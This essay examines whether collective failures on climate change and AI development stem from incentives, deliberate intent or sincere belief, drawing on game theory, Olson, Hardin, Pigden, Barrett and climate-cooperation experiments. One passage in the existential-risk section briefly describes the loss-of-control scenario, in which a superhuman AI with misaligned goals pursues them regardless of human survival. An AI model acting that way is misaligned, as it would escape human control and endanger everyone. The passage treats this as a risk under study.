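# Incentives or Intent: Explaining Collective Failures on Climate Change and AI Risk

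## What are the rival explanations of a collective failure?

A collective failure is an outcome that most members of a group would prefer to avoid but that the group causes or fails to prevent. The depletion of ocean fisheries is a standard example, and climate change is the best-known current one. Some researchers also include the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Writers disagree about what causes these failures. On an incentive-based account, the cause is rewards and penalties that would lead almost anyone in the same position to act the same way. On an intent-based account, particular actors foresaw the harm and acted to cause it, conceal it or keep it from being stopped. On a belief-based account, the parties failed to cooperate because they sincerely believed that the risk was small or that the remedy would be worse.

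In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to aim for 1.5°C. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that the world will now pass 1.5°C, after decades of insufficient action. Current policies would lead to as much as 2.8°C of warming by 2100, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming would be 2.6°C if countries carried out their pledges in full, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. Governments have thus promised less than their shared goal requires and enacted less than they promised, and both shortfalls need explaining.

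There is less evidence of a collective failure on AI than on climate change. Dasdan (2025) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that leading researchers warn of catastrophe and major laboratories publicly commit themselves to safety, while investment accelerates and voluntary pauses do not happen. But the worst harms that researchers predict have not occurred, and governments have not agreed on a limit for AI comparable to the Paris goal, so it is disputed whether there has been a failure at all.

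### Existential risk

Writers on both subjects often speak of *existential risk*. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A conventional world war falls outside this definition because humanity could eventually recover. Courts and politicians use "existential" more loosely. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice unanimously described climate change as "an existential problem of planetary proportions", according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Rules Tackling Climate Crisis is an International Legal Obligation* (2025). That description is a judgement about the gravity and reach of the harm and includes no estimate of the chance of extinction.

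Scholars dispute whether climate change meets the strict definition. Toby Ord and William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction from warming very low, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). John Halstead puts the odds that climate change kills everyone very near zero, according to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider the worst cases "dangerously underexplored". They cite an 18% probability that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. They argue that warming could set off wars and food or financial crises that worsen one another, or leave humanity unable to recover from some other disaster. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022)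 agree that such scenarios deserve study but reply that scientific reports and public debate already overemphasise them.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count, since Ord and MacAskill's conclusion is about warming that kills people directly, whereas most of the reasons in *Climate Endgame* are about indirect routes. Kemp and colleagues also object to the term itself, because nobody can say what would curtail humanity's potential without first deciding what humanity should value in the long run. Kemp (2023) went further and rejected the common question "Is climate change an existential threat?" as not sensible.

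Discussions of AI usually use the strict sense. Researchers most often discuss a loss of control, in which developers build a system with superhuman planning ability and goals that do not match human ones, and the system acts on those goals with no regard for human survival. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI authors in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction or something equally bad. Ord estimates a one in ten chance of extinction from AI in the coming century. These figures are subjective, with no comparable event to check them against, and many research leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

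### Ten countries

A group can fail in this way even when every member understands the danger and wishes the others well. Suppose ten countries must each decide whether to abate, or cut emissions. Abating costs a country 3.5 and gives each of the ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 1. The total benefit is 10, of which 9 goes to other countries. That 9 is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides.

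A country that abates alone gains 1 and pays 3.5, for a net of −2.5. If all ten abate, each gains 10 and pays 3.5, for a net of 6.5. When *k* other countries abate, a country gets *k* if it abstains and *k* + 1 − 3.5 = *k* − 2.5 if it joins them, so abstaining is better by 2.5 for every value of *k*.

| Other countries that abate | Payoff from abating | Payoff from abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
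| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |

The only *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own, is for no country to abate. Every country then gets 0, but each would get 6.5 if all abated. This is a *collective action problem*, in which each party does best by not contributing, although all would be better off if all contributed. A country that abstains while the other nine abate gets 9, more than any of the nine. It is *free-riding*, or benefiting from others' contributions without contributing itself.

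The dilemma arises only when the cost of abatement is between 1 and 10. Below 1, each country would abate for its own sake, and above 10, abatement would leave all of them poorer even if all took part.

### Olson and Hardin

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a common goal unless someone coerces them or separately rewards those who do, even when everyone agrees about the goal and the method. Social scientists had often assumed that people with a common interest would act to further it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives a single member's reasoning for not contributing: if the supply of the common good is inadequate, one more contribution will not make it adequate, and if the supply is adequate, the member can enjoy it without contributing.

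Small groups can do somewhat better. Suppose one of the ten countries is so large that each act of abatement is worth 4 to it. That country will abate alone, for a gain of 0.5, and the other nine will each gain 1 without abating. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He expected that voluntary action in small groups would usually stop short of the best level for the whole group.

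Three years later the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave the idea its most famous image, which he took from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Herdsmen share a pasture that is open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing does damage of about −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction. So he keeps adding animals, as do the others, until the pasture fails. Polluters put something into the commons instead of taking something out, but their incentive is the same, because each polluter's share of the damage costs less than cleaning the waste. In a later encyclopedia entry for Econlib, Hardin listed the greenhouse effect among the results of treating the unowned atmosphere as a common dump.

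Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience because people who heed them lose ground to people who don't. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and fines. In the ten-country example, a penalty of more than 2.5 on any country that abstains would lead every country to abate. Each would end with 6.5 instead of 0, so all ten have a selfish reason to vote for a rule that binds them.

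Hardin's own subject was population growth, and he concluded that people must give up the freedom to have as many children as they choose. His pasture example has outlasted that conclusion, though in a narrower form. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin later wrote of the ruin of an "unmanaged commons", and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that managed shared resources successfully. In a 1969 reply, Beryl Crowe argued that Hardin's remedy, mutual coercion, works only if people share enough values to agree on it, the state can enforce it, and the agency in charge does not end up serving the groups it regulates.

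### When assurance is enough

Some failures of cooperation don't call for coercion. The *prisoner's dilemma* is the ten-country problem reduced to two players. When a country cooperates, it loses 3 and both countries gain 2. Each cell of the table lists country A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

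Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other country does, so both defect and both lose by it.

If cooperating still costs 3 but each country gets a benefit of 4 only when both cooperate, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, or trust dilemma. The name comes from the story of hunters who can catch a stag only together.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
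| **A defects** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a country that abandons it drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a country that cooperates alone loses 3. Which equilibrium the countries reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A believes that B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, to A. Defecting is worth 0, so A should cooperate if *p* exceeds 0.75.

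Inspections or a credible public commitment might create that much confidence without any penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same confidence doesn't help, because a country that is certain the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. Much of the disagreement over whether rivals could agree to slow down is about which of these tables describes their situation.

### Three accounts of one outcome

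Suppose none of the ten countries has abated. On the incentive-based account, the payoffs are enough to explain this, and a change of leaders would alter nothing. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* gives this kind of explanation for competition in general, and Dasdan applies one to AI. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, choices that harm others, an advantage to defecting whatever the others do, a better result for all if all cooperated, and serious obstacles to enforcement. He argues that AI development meets all five. His paper is a single-author working paper, and its conclusion depends heavily on the claim that defecting is always advantageous. If AI developers are in a stag hunt, that claim is false, and assurance that others will cooperate might be enough.

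On the belief-based account, the governments estimate the payoffs differently. A government that puts the benefit of abatement at 0.3 per country, instead of 1, expects a total benefit of 3 from abatement that costs 3.5. It would refuse to abate even if it could bind all the others to do the same, so by its own estimate it is not free-riding. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* notes that President Donald Trump has called climate change a hoax. This could be an example, although a public statement is weak evidence of what a politician believes. The disagreement among AI researchers about extinction risk is a better example.

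Olson's argument limits how much beliefs can explain, because a large group can fail to act even when its members agree completely. But beliefs still matter, because penalizing those who do not contribute requires votes, and people who doubt the danger have little reason to vote for a penalty.

The intent-based account adds someone who works to keep the outcome as it is. A coal exporter might know that the benefit is 1 and persuade the others that it is 0.3, or lobby against a penalty all ten would otherwise have adopted. Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*, on UNEP's 2025 findings, quoted a critic who held "continued climate deception and obstruction by fossil fuel interests" directly responsible, along with inaction by richer nations.

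More than one explanation can be true of the same failure. When voters are deceived, they act on a sincere but mistaken belief, and the deceiver's intent explains why they hold it. Incentives can also distort belief without any deceiver. Hardin remarked that an individual benefits from the ability to deny the truth even though society as a whole suffers.

Intent itself comes in grades.

- *Harm unforeseen.* A factory owner in 1800 burned coal with no idea that it would warm the planet.
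- *Harm foreseen and accepted.* A herdsman knows that the pasture is failing and adds an animal anyway, since the others will add theirs.
- *Harm foreseen, then concealed or defended.* A company learns what its product does and hides the evidence, or pays to defeat the rule that would restrain it.
- *Harm as the aim.* The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve agent attacks and tried to weaponise anthrax, hoped to wipe out everyone except its own few thousand members. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects groups of this kind to be rare.

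Conduct does not always fit a single explanation. Hardin described cattlemen on the public ranges of the American West who kept pressing federal officials to allow larger herds, to the point of erosion, with only an "ambivalent understanding" of the damage.

The dispute is over whether oil executives and AI developers merely accepted a harm that they foresaw, or went on to conceal or defend it. Almost nobody argues that the executives want a hotter planet or that the developers want human extinction. The incentive-based account easily explains acceptance, since a herdsman in Hardin's example who understands the whole problem still gains +1 from adding an animal and bears only a fraction of the −1 loss. Concealment and obstruction can prevent the agreement on which Hardin's remedy depends. But incentives may explain concealment too, if almost any manager with the same pay and shareholders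 would hide the evidence. An intent-based account therefore has to establish both that particular people knew of the harm and that the outcome would have been different without them.

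## What evidence could tell incentives from intent?

A harmful outcome often looks the same whether or not somebody planned it, so it is hard to establish what difference particular people made. Philosophers and social scientists have argued since the 1940s about when a plan explains a social event better than the situation people faced. That debate has produced several practical tests.

### Popper and the "conspiracy theory of society"

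In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the "conspiracy theory of society", his name for the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted it and who "planned and conspired to bring it about". He saw it as a secular descendant of the belief that Homer's gods directed events at Troy. Popper accepted that people conspire, but he argued that few conspiracies succeed because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he concluded that social science should explain the unforeseen consequences of intentional action.

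In *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories* (1995), the philosopher Charles Pigden replied that nobody holds the theory Popper refuted, that every social event is the work of successful plotters. But some events may be. Every coup requires a secret plan, and some coups succeed. In 1688 a group of English noblemen conspired to invite William of Orange to invade, leading officers of James II's army arranged in advance to desert him, and the political order William founded has lasted. A plan can also explain an event the planners never wanted, as when the failed plot against Mikhail Gorbachev hastened the end of the Soviet Union.

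Pigden examines in detail how George II delayed announcing his chief minister after coming to the British throne in 1727. Rival factions in Parliament bid for his favour by raising the Civil List, his official income, far above what any earlier king had received. Someone close to him, probably Queen Caroline, may have arranged the delay to get him more money. He may instead have been undecided at first, and then been advised to keep his choice quiet. Or he may simply have been slow to decide, and the delay happened to benefit him. The size of the grant is equally consistent with all three explanations. The best evidence comes from the papers of the Duke of Newcastle, an ally of the minister Robert Walpole. They show Walpole discussing the Civil List with the new king on 15 June, one day after news of the old king's death reached England, when Walpole was still ostensibly in disgrace. Pigden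 concludes that there probably was a conspiracy, with Walpole as its prime mover.

Pigden answers the objection that such explanations are too complicated by pointing out that the simpler story is sometimes false. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran a secret programme against people it considered subversive, and its agents sent anonymous letters meant to break up activists' marriages. A husband who assumed that a malicious acquaintance had written such a letter would have chosen the simpler explanation and been wrong. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, reports that most philosophers now favour judging each conspiracy theory on its own merits, though he defends a more general suspicion.

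Popper's objection keeps some force even so. People can plan an outcome, and the outcome can follow, without the plan having produced it.

### Invisible hands and hidden hands

An *invisible-hand explanation* shows how a pattern that looks designed can arise among people who didn't intend it. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1994) cites Carl Menger's account of how money came into use and Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation as examples. He describes two processes that can produce such patterns. A filter eliminates whatever doesn't fit the pattern. In an equilibrium process, each party adjusts to its surroundings, which changes its neighbours' surroundings, as when one household's move prompts another's. Nozick calls the opposite a *hidden-hand explanation*, in which events that look accidental or unconnected turn out to result from design.

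The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit divided invisible-hand explanations into an aggregative model, in which many separate actions add up to a pattern, and an evolutionary model, in which a pattern survives because it does something useful. In *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) argued that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand against social planners fail to distinguish the two models. An institution that nobody designed may have no useful function. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, found that even the aggregative model covers more than one kind of explanation, and he treated "genetic" explanations, which describe how a pattern began, separately.

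A pattern can start for one reason and continue for another. Nozick sketches how a ruling class might form without anyone intending it. Rich parents send their children to the same schools, the children marry one another, companies recruit directors from familiar circles, and organisations form to deal with the government on shared concerns. Once the class exists, its members may maintain it deliberately. An incentive-based account might likewise be right about how an industry came to do harm but wrong about why the harm continued.

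Nozick also considers institutions whose designers arrange the incentives so that the people inside will produce a particular pattern without seeing it. The participants act as they do because of the incentives, which exist because the designers intended the pattern.

An invisible-hand model shows only that a pattern could have arisen without a planner. *The Virtual Reality of the Invisible Hand* acknowledges that such accounts can look like armchair constructions, and distinguishes theoretical accounts from historical ones. The ten-country example is theoretical, so it does not show whether real governments failed for the same reason.

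### Mechanisms

"Climate policy stays weak because weak policy benefits oil companies" is a *functional explanation*, one that explains a thing by its effects. In his 1982 paper *Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory*, which the blog post *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012) summarises, the social theorist Jon Elster urged Marxists to give up such explanations and use game theory to help explain social relations through the choices of individuals. A benefit comes after the behaviour that produces it, so it cannot explain that behaviour unless some mechanism leads back from the benefit to the behaviour. For example, the oil companies may have foreseen the benefit and lobbied for weak policy, or politicians who favoured strong policy may have lost their donors and then their seats.

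The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe was more hopeful. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (Williams, 2004) quotes his view that many social, psychological and biological processes can provide the link. On this view, researchers can test a functional explanation like any other causal claim, but they still have to find the link.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) describes a mechanism that works whatever people's motives are. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic pattern changes, although no traveller has changed course. Similarly, firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully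 says that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm will come to use less labour. Alchian did not deny that business people act on purpose, but he wrote that individual motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary".

Selection of this kind requires actors who behave differently and a penalty severe enough to eliminate the losers. Companies often meet both conditions, but national governments do so less clearly, since a country that cuts emissions at its own expense doesn't go bankrupt and disappear. Survival is also weak evidence of shrewdness. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair stops when the early loser has drawn level. If they tossed once a second for eight hours a day, luck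 alone would keep about a hundred pairs playing after ten years.

Debra Satz and John Ferejohn's *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) identifies when a person's position explains their conduct best. Rational choice theory treats behaviour as the best available means to a person's ends, and most philosophers had read it as a theory of what goes on in people's heads. Protevi (2016) describes Satz and Ferejohn's alternative in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. Where competition is severe, an analyst can infer people's interests from their positions, and the pattern of behaviour persists if others take those positions. Satz and Ferejohn thought the theory "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained". It therefore works better for firms in competitive markets than for consumers, and for political parties than for voters. They also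 accepted that a structural explanation must be compatible with at least one account of what individuals do, which partly meets Elster's demand. *Rational choice explanations in political science* similarly distinguishes the versions of the theory that political scientists apply to individuals from those they apply to collective actors.

If Satz and Ferejohn are right, incentives best explain a firm's behavior when the firm would soon fail if it behaved differently. Incentives explain less about the behavior of a monopoly, or of a company profitable enough to absorb the cost of acting well.

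### Four tests and a paper trail

A change of leadership comes fairly close to testing whether someone else in the same position would have acted the same way. If a company's conduct stays the same under four successive leaders, the position probably explains it better than their characters do. But boards tend to appoint people who resemble the last leader, so consistent conduct does not prove that almost anyone would have done the same.

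One test is whether actors with the same incentives acted differently. If two companies sold similar products to similar customers, and one published its safety research while the other hid it, then the incentives left room for choice. It also matters what happened to the company that published. If it lost its customers and closed, its honesty is the kind of variation Alchian would expect to see before competition eliminates unprofitable firms. If it prospered, competition cannot have forced the other company to hide its research. The comparison depends on how closely the two companies match, and companies that look alike may have very different amounts at stake.

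One test is whether the supposed cause came before the effect. A lobbying campaign that began after a legislature had dropped a bill cannot explain why the bill failed. Walpole's talk with the king passes this test because it took place before Parliament settled the Civil List. People also act on what they expect, so a campaign may start before there is a bill to oppose. In that case, the expectation is the cause, and investigators should look for evidence of it.

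One test is whether a pattern continued after its supposed cause disappeared. In Alchian's example of the travellers, moving the petrol to another road moves the traffic there. If a subsidy ends and the conduct it rewarded stops, the subsidy was probably sustaining that conduct. If a lobbying group disbands and similar bills keep failing, its lobbying was probably not the main obstacle. But several things usually change at once, and a pattern can outlast whatever started it, as with Nozick's ruling class.

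Documents can provide evidence of what people knew and when, which conduct alone cannot. Two companies may sell the same dangerous product with the same reassuring label, one believing it safe and the other having read its own laboratory's warning. Dated memos, minutes and budgets can distinguish them.

Documents have limits as well. In Alchian's example, businessmen sincerely deny responding to wages, yet wages explain the change in their industry. Nozick notes the reverse possibility, that everyone aims at a pattern and it appears, but not because of their efforts. So a memo that sets out a plan to delay a law proves intent, but it doesn't prove that the plan delayed the law. The surviving record is also skewed. Pigden observes that conspiracies often come to light when they begin to go wrong, as Watergate did. Known conspiracies may therefore fail more often than unknown ones, which weakens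 any argument from the record that plots seldom succeed.

### A firm that hides a hazard

Suppose five firms sell solvent at 100 a drum, and each drum costs 95 to make. Firm A's laboratory finds that the fumes damage workers' lungs. If A publishes the study, it will have to install ventilation that adds 8 to the cost of a drum. Its rivals will still charge 100, so A will lose 3 on every drum instead of making 5. Its managers read the study and keep it secret.

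Competition explains why the managers wanted to hide the danger, since without cheaper rivals they would have had much less reason to fear honesty. The workers were left to breathe the fumes without a warning because the managers knew of the danger and chose to conceal it. Both explanations are true, and they answer different questions. The five firms could also produce what looks like a conspiracy without agreeing on anything, if each made the same discovery and hid it separately. Pigden calls such patterns "quasi-conspiracies" and thinks they are probably quite common.

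These tests can show how much incentives and intent each contribute. If the board replaces the managers and the new ones also read the study and hide it, the incentive mattered more than the individuals. If firm B publishes a similar study, keeps its customers and stays profitable, firm A's managers had more freedom than they thought. If firm A suppressed the study years before it had any rivals, fear of being undercut cannot have been the reason.

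Suppose a regulator proposes that all five firms install ventilation. Every firm's cost would rise to 103 a drum. If the price rises to 108, each firm will again make 5 a drum, and no rival will be able to undercut an honest firm. A firm that hid the hazard only because of its rivals should accept the rule, as the ten countries would accept a binding penalty. If A instead pays to defeat the rule, pressure from rivals doesn't explain its conduct.

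A might still oppose the rule for a selfish reason. At the higher price, each firm might sell only 900 drums, and its profit would fall from 5,000 to 4,500. That is also an incentive, but it is an industry's ordinary wish to protect its income at other people's expense, and a rule that binds every firm does not remove it. Evidence about whether companies welcomed or resisted binding rules is therefore more informative than evidence that they behaved badly without them.

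### What would count against each account

Incentives are a doubtful explanation if comparable actors behaved differently and still did well, if behavior changed sharply with the person in charge, or if the behavior continued after the reward was gone. Evidence against intent would include people who didn't know about the harm acting the same way, the outcome being settled before the supposed culprits acted, or the same thing happening where they had no influence.

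The evidence against explaining a failure by sincere belief is mostly private conduct that contradicts public statements. A manager who tells workers that the fumes are harmless and then moves his own office upwind does not believe what he says. Incentives can also shape sincere beliefs, and they probably have if everyone who would lose from a rule doubts the danger and everyone who would gain from it is convinced.

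Each account can also fail by explaining too much. Elster complained that some Marxists attributed every action of the state to the interests of capitalists. When a government acted against those interests in the short term, they said it was protecting them in the long term. Critics of rational choice theory, whom Johnson (1996) quotes, similarly complained that its practitioners ignored awkward facts or got round them by "post hoc alterations to deductive arguments".

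An incentive explanation can be made to fit whatever a firm does. If the firm hides a study, it wanted the profit. If it publishes the study, it wanted a good reputation, and if it delays, decisions take time and effort. Someone who accepts all three explanations could not have predicted what the firm would do and has learned nothing from what it did. Researchers can avoid this mistake by describing the incentive before they look at the conduct and naming some conduct that it rules out. People who believe in a plot can make the same mistake when they treat missing documents as proof that the plotters hid the evidence.

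### Explaining and excusing

Explaining why people did something does not settle whether they were to blame. Nozick makes a similar point about patterns when he calls the notion of an invisible-hand explanation "descriptive, not normative" and adds that a pattern that arises this way may be undesirable. Suppose nine in ten managers would have hidden firm A's study. That figure helps predict what another manager would do, but whether firm A's manager deserves blame depends on other facts, such as what he knew, how badly the workers stood to suffer, and what he stood to lose by being honest. Losing a bonus is a poor excuse for letting workers breathe poison, even if most managers would have done the same.

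Intent doesn't always imply guilt. Pigden judges a conspiracy by its purposes, circumstances and methods, and points out that the Allies needed covert plots to win the Second World War. A company might also plan in secret to defeat a regulation that its managers believe will do harm.

Incentives and intent are also connected in the choice of remedies, because blame can change incentives. Firm A gains 8 a drum, or 8,000 a year, by hiding the study. If inspectors have a one in five chance of discovering the concealment, a fine of more than 40,000 makes honesty more profitable on average, both for the current managers and for whoever replaces them.

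## Is slow climate action a free-rider problem?

Economists usually describe climate negotiations as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the ten-country example, abating costs a country 3.5 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1, so every country abstains unless something changes its payoffs. Hardin's remedy was a penalty that all parties agree to, but there is no world government to collect it, and a sovereign state can refuse any treaty. A climate treaty therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining.

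### A treaty of four

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) worked out how many countries can sustain such a treaty. In one version of his model, each government first decides whether to join. The members then choose together whether to abate, based on which option gives them the higher joint payoff, and they always carry out that choice. The outsiders choose separately and never abate.

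If *s* members all abate, each of them gets *s* − 3.5. Three members would get −0.5 each, so they don't abate. Four members would get 0.5 each, so they do, and the six outsiders get 4 each.

The stable treaty size is four, because no country then gains by leaving or joining. If a member leaves, the remaining three stop abating, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. If an outsider joins, five countries abate and the newcomer gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 instead of the 4 it had before. A treaty of five would soon lose a member, because the other four would keep abating without it.

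That four-country treaty is worth 26 to the world, compared with 65 if all ten countries abated. The model doesn't predict which four will join. Each country would rather be one of the six that stay out, so each has a reason to hold out in the hope that others will join.

The stable size depends on the cost of abating.

| Cost of abating | Stable number of members | World gain from the treaty | World gain if all ten abate |
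|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When abating costs 9.5, the treaty breaks even only if all ten countries take part. If any country left, the treaty would end, so none leaves, but they gain little from it. When abating costs 1.5, two countries are enough to make the treaty worthwhile, and the other eight can leave the abatement to them. Barrett concluded that governments can sustain cooperation among all countries only when the total gains from it are small.

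He also distinguished free-riding from cheating. A member that breaks its promises does no more damage than a country that never joined, so a threat strong enough to keep countries in a treaty will also make them comply with it. On his account, the difficulty is getting countries to join a demanding treaty, and good compliance does not prove that a treaty achieved much.

### Repeated play and unequal countries

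Governments negotiate year after year, which gives them a chance to punish defectors. Suppose all ten countries agree to abate until one of them defects, and then never to abate again, a strategy game theorists call Grim. A defector would get 9 once and 0 in every later period, instead of 6.5 in every period, so a patient government would not defect. In theory, the threat works for any number of countries.

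Barrett did not find this threat credible. To punish one defector, the other nine countries would have to give up 6.5 each in every later period. All ten would prefer to forgive and start again, and a government that expects forgiveness has little reason to fear the threat. He therefore looked for a punishment that the other countries would want to carry out. Under a rule called Getting-Even, a country that has skipped abatement for one period must then abate alone for one period. The offender gets −2.5 in that period and each of the others gets 1. With *N* countries, the punishers could get *N* − 3.5 each by forgiving at once, so they will punish only if *N* − 3.5 is no more than 1. The largest whole number of countries that satisfies this is again four.

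Other theorists are less pessimistic about repeated games. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* proposes a strategy called linear compensation (LinC), in which a country that falls short owes extra abatement later. Countries could negotiate how to share the highest achievable total payoff, then use LinC to implement the deal. The scheme still requires governments to accept larger abatement obligations after a year in which they fall short.

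The treaty of four also assumes that all the countries are alike. Suppose again that one country is large enough to get 4 from each act of abatement. It could abate and also pay each of the other nine 2.6 to abate. A small country that accepts gets 10 − 3.5 + 2.6 = 9.1, slightly more than the 9 it would get by refusing while the rest abate. All ten countries then abate voluntarily, and the large country spends 26.9 in all and receives 40, a gain of 13.1.

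*The anti-paradox of cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2019) showed that side payments of this kind can make full participation stable for many distributions of costs and benefits, including some with very large gains. Full participation can be stable even without payments if the countries that benefit most also have the lowest costs. *International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2018) reached the opposite result with a different model, in which countries differ in how badly pollution hurts them. These differences did not enlarge the stable coalitions and sometimes broke up agreements that identical countries would have kept. The exact number of members in the basic model therefore deserves little weight. All these models include the temptation to let others cut emissions, but they differ on whether money can overcome it.

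The number of countries in a treaty is a poor test of the free-rider theory, because countries would happily sign a treaty that required nothing of them. The average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, while one standard version of the theory limits membership to three, as *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* notes. A better test is how much the members do that they would not have done without the treaty.

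### Groups with a shared target

Experiments can isolate the incentives because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), players in groups of six started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it.

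| Risk of loss if the group fell short | Average left per person if nobody paid | Left per person if all paid half | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The failures have different explanations. At a 10% risk, the members were better off financially if nobody paid, so those groups were not in a collective action problem. At a 50% risk, meeting the target and paying nothing were worth the same. Failure clearly hurt everyone only at 90%, where the game was a kind of stag hunt. If the other five had already put in €100, a player who supplied the last €20 kept €20, while one who refused could expect €4. Half the groups at this risk level still failed. A later paper, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, used this 90% version as its baseline when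 it gave players unequal starting sums.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target to the others and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

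The group would reach the target if each student contributed fifteen chips, at a cost of €6 a person. A student who contributed none while the other nine gave fifteen each would save €6 but trigger a loss of €15, so it paid to contribute as long as the others did. The experimenters then varied what the students knew. In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. In others the target was uncertain, and a computerised wheel picked a number between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid.

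| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

The payoffs explain most of the collapse, because uncertainty about the threshold turned a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold was known, one missing chip could cost every player €15, but when it was unknown, each chip above 100 lowered the chance of that loss by only one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 return added, each chip was worth €0.20 to each player and €2 to the group of ten, but a player who had used up the cheap chips had to pay €1 to contribute another.

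Also, when only the threshold was uncertain, about 82% of the students contributed less than they had pledged. In these groups, the average proposal was 166 chips, pledges added up to 158 on average, and the average group contributed 77. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, or nothing was, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg compared the shortfall under an uncertain threshold to climate diplomacy, in which governments agree on a limit, pledge less than it requires and may then do less than they pledged.

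In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg later predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty about the tipping point was below a certain level and fail when it was above it. In their experiments, behaviour changed sharply around that level. Better climate science might therefore do little for cooperation until it reduces the uncertainty below that level. An uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

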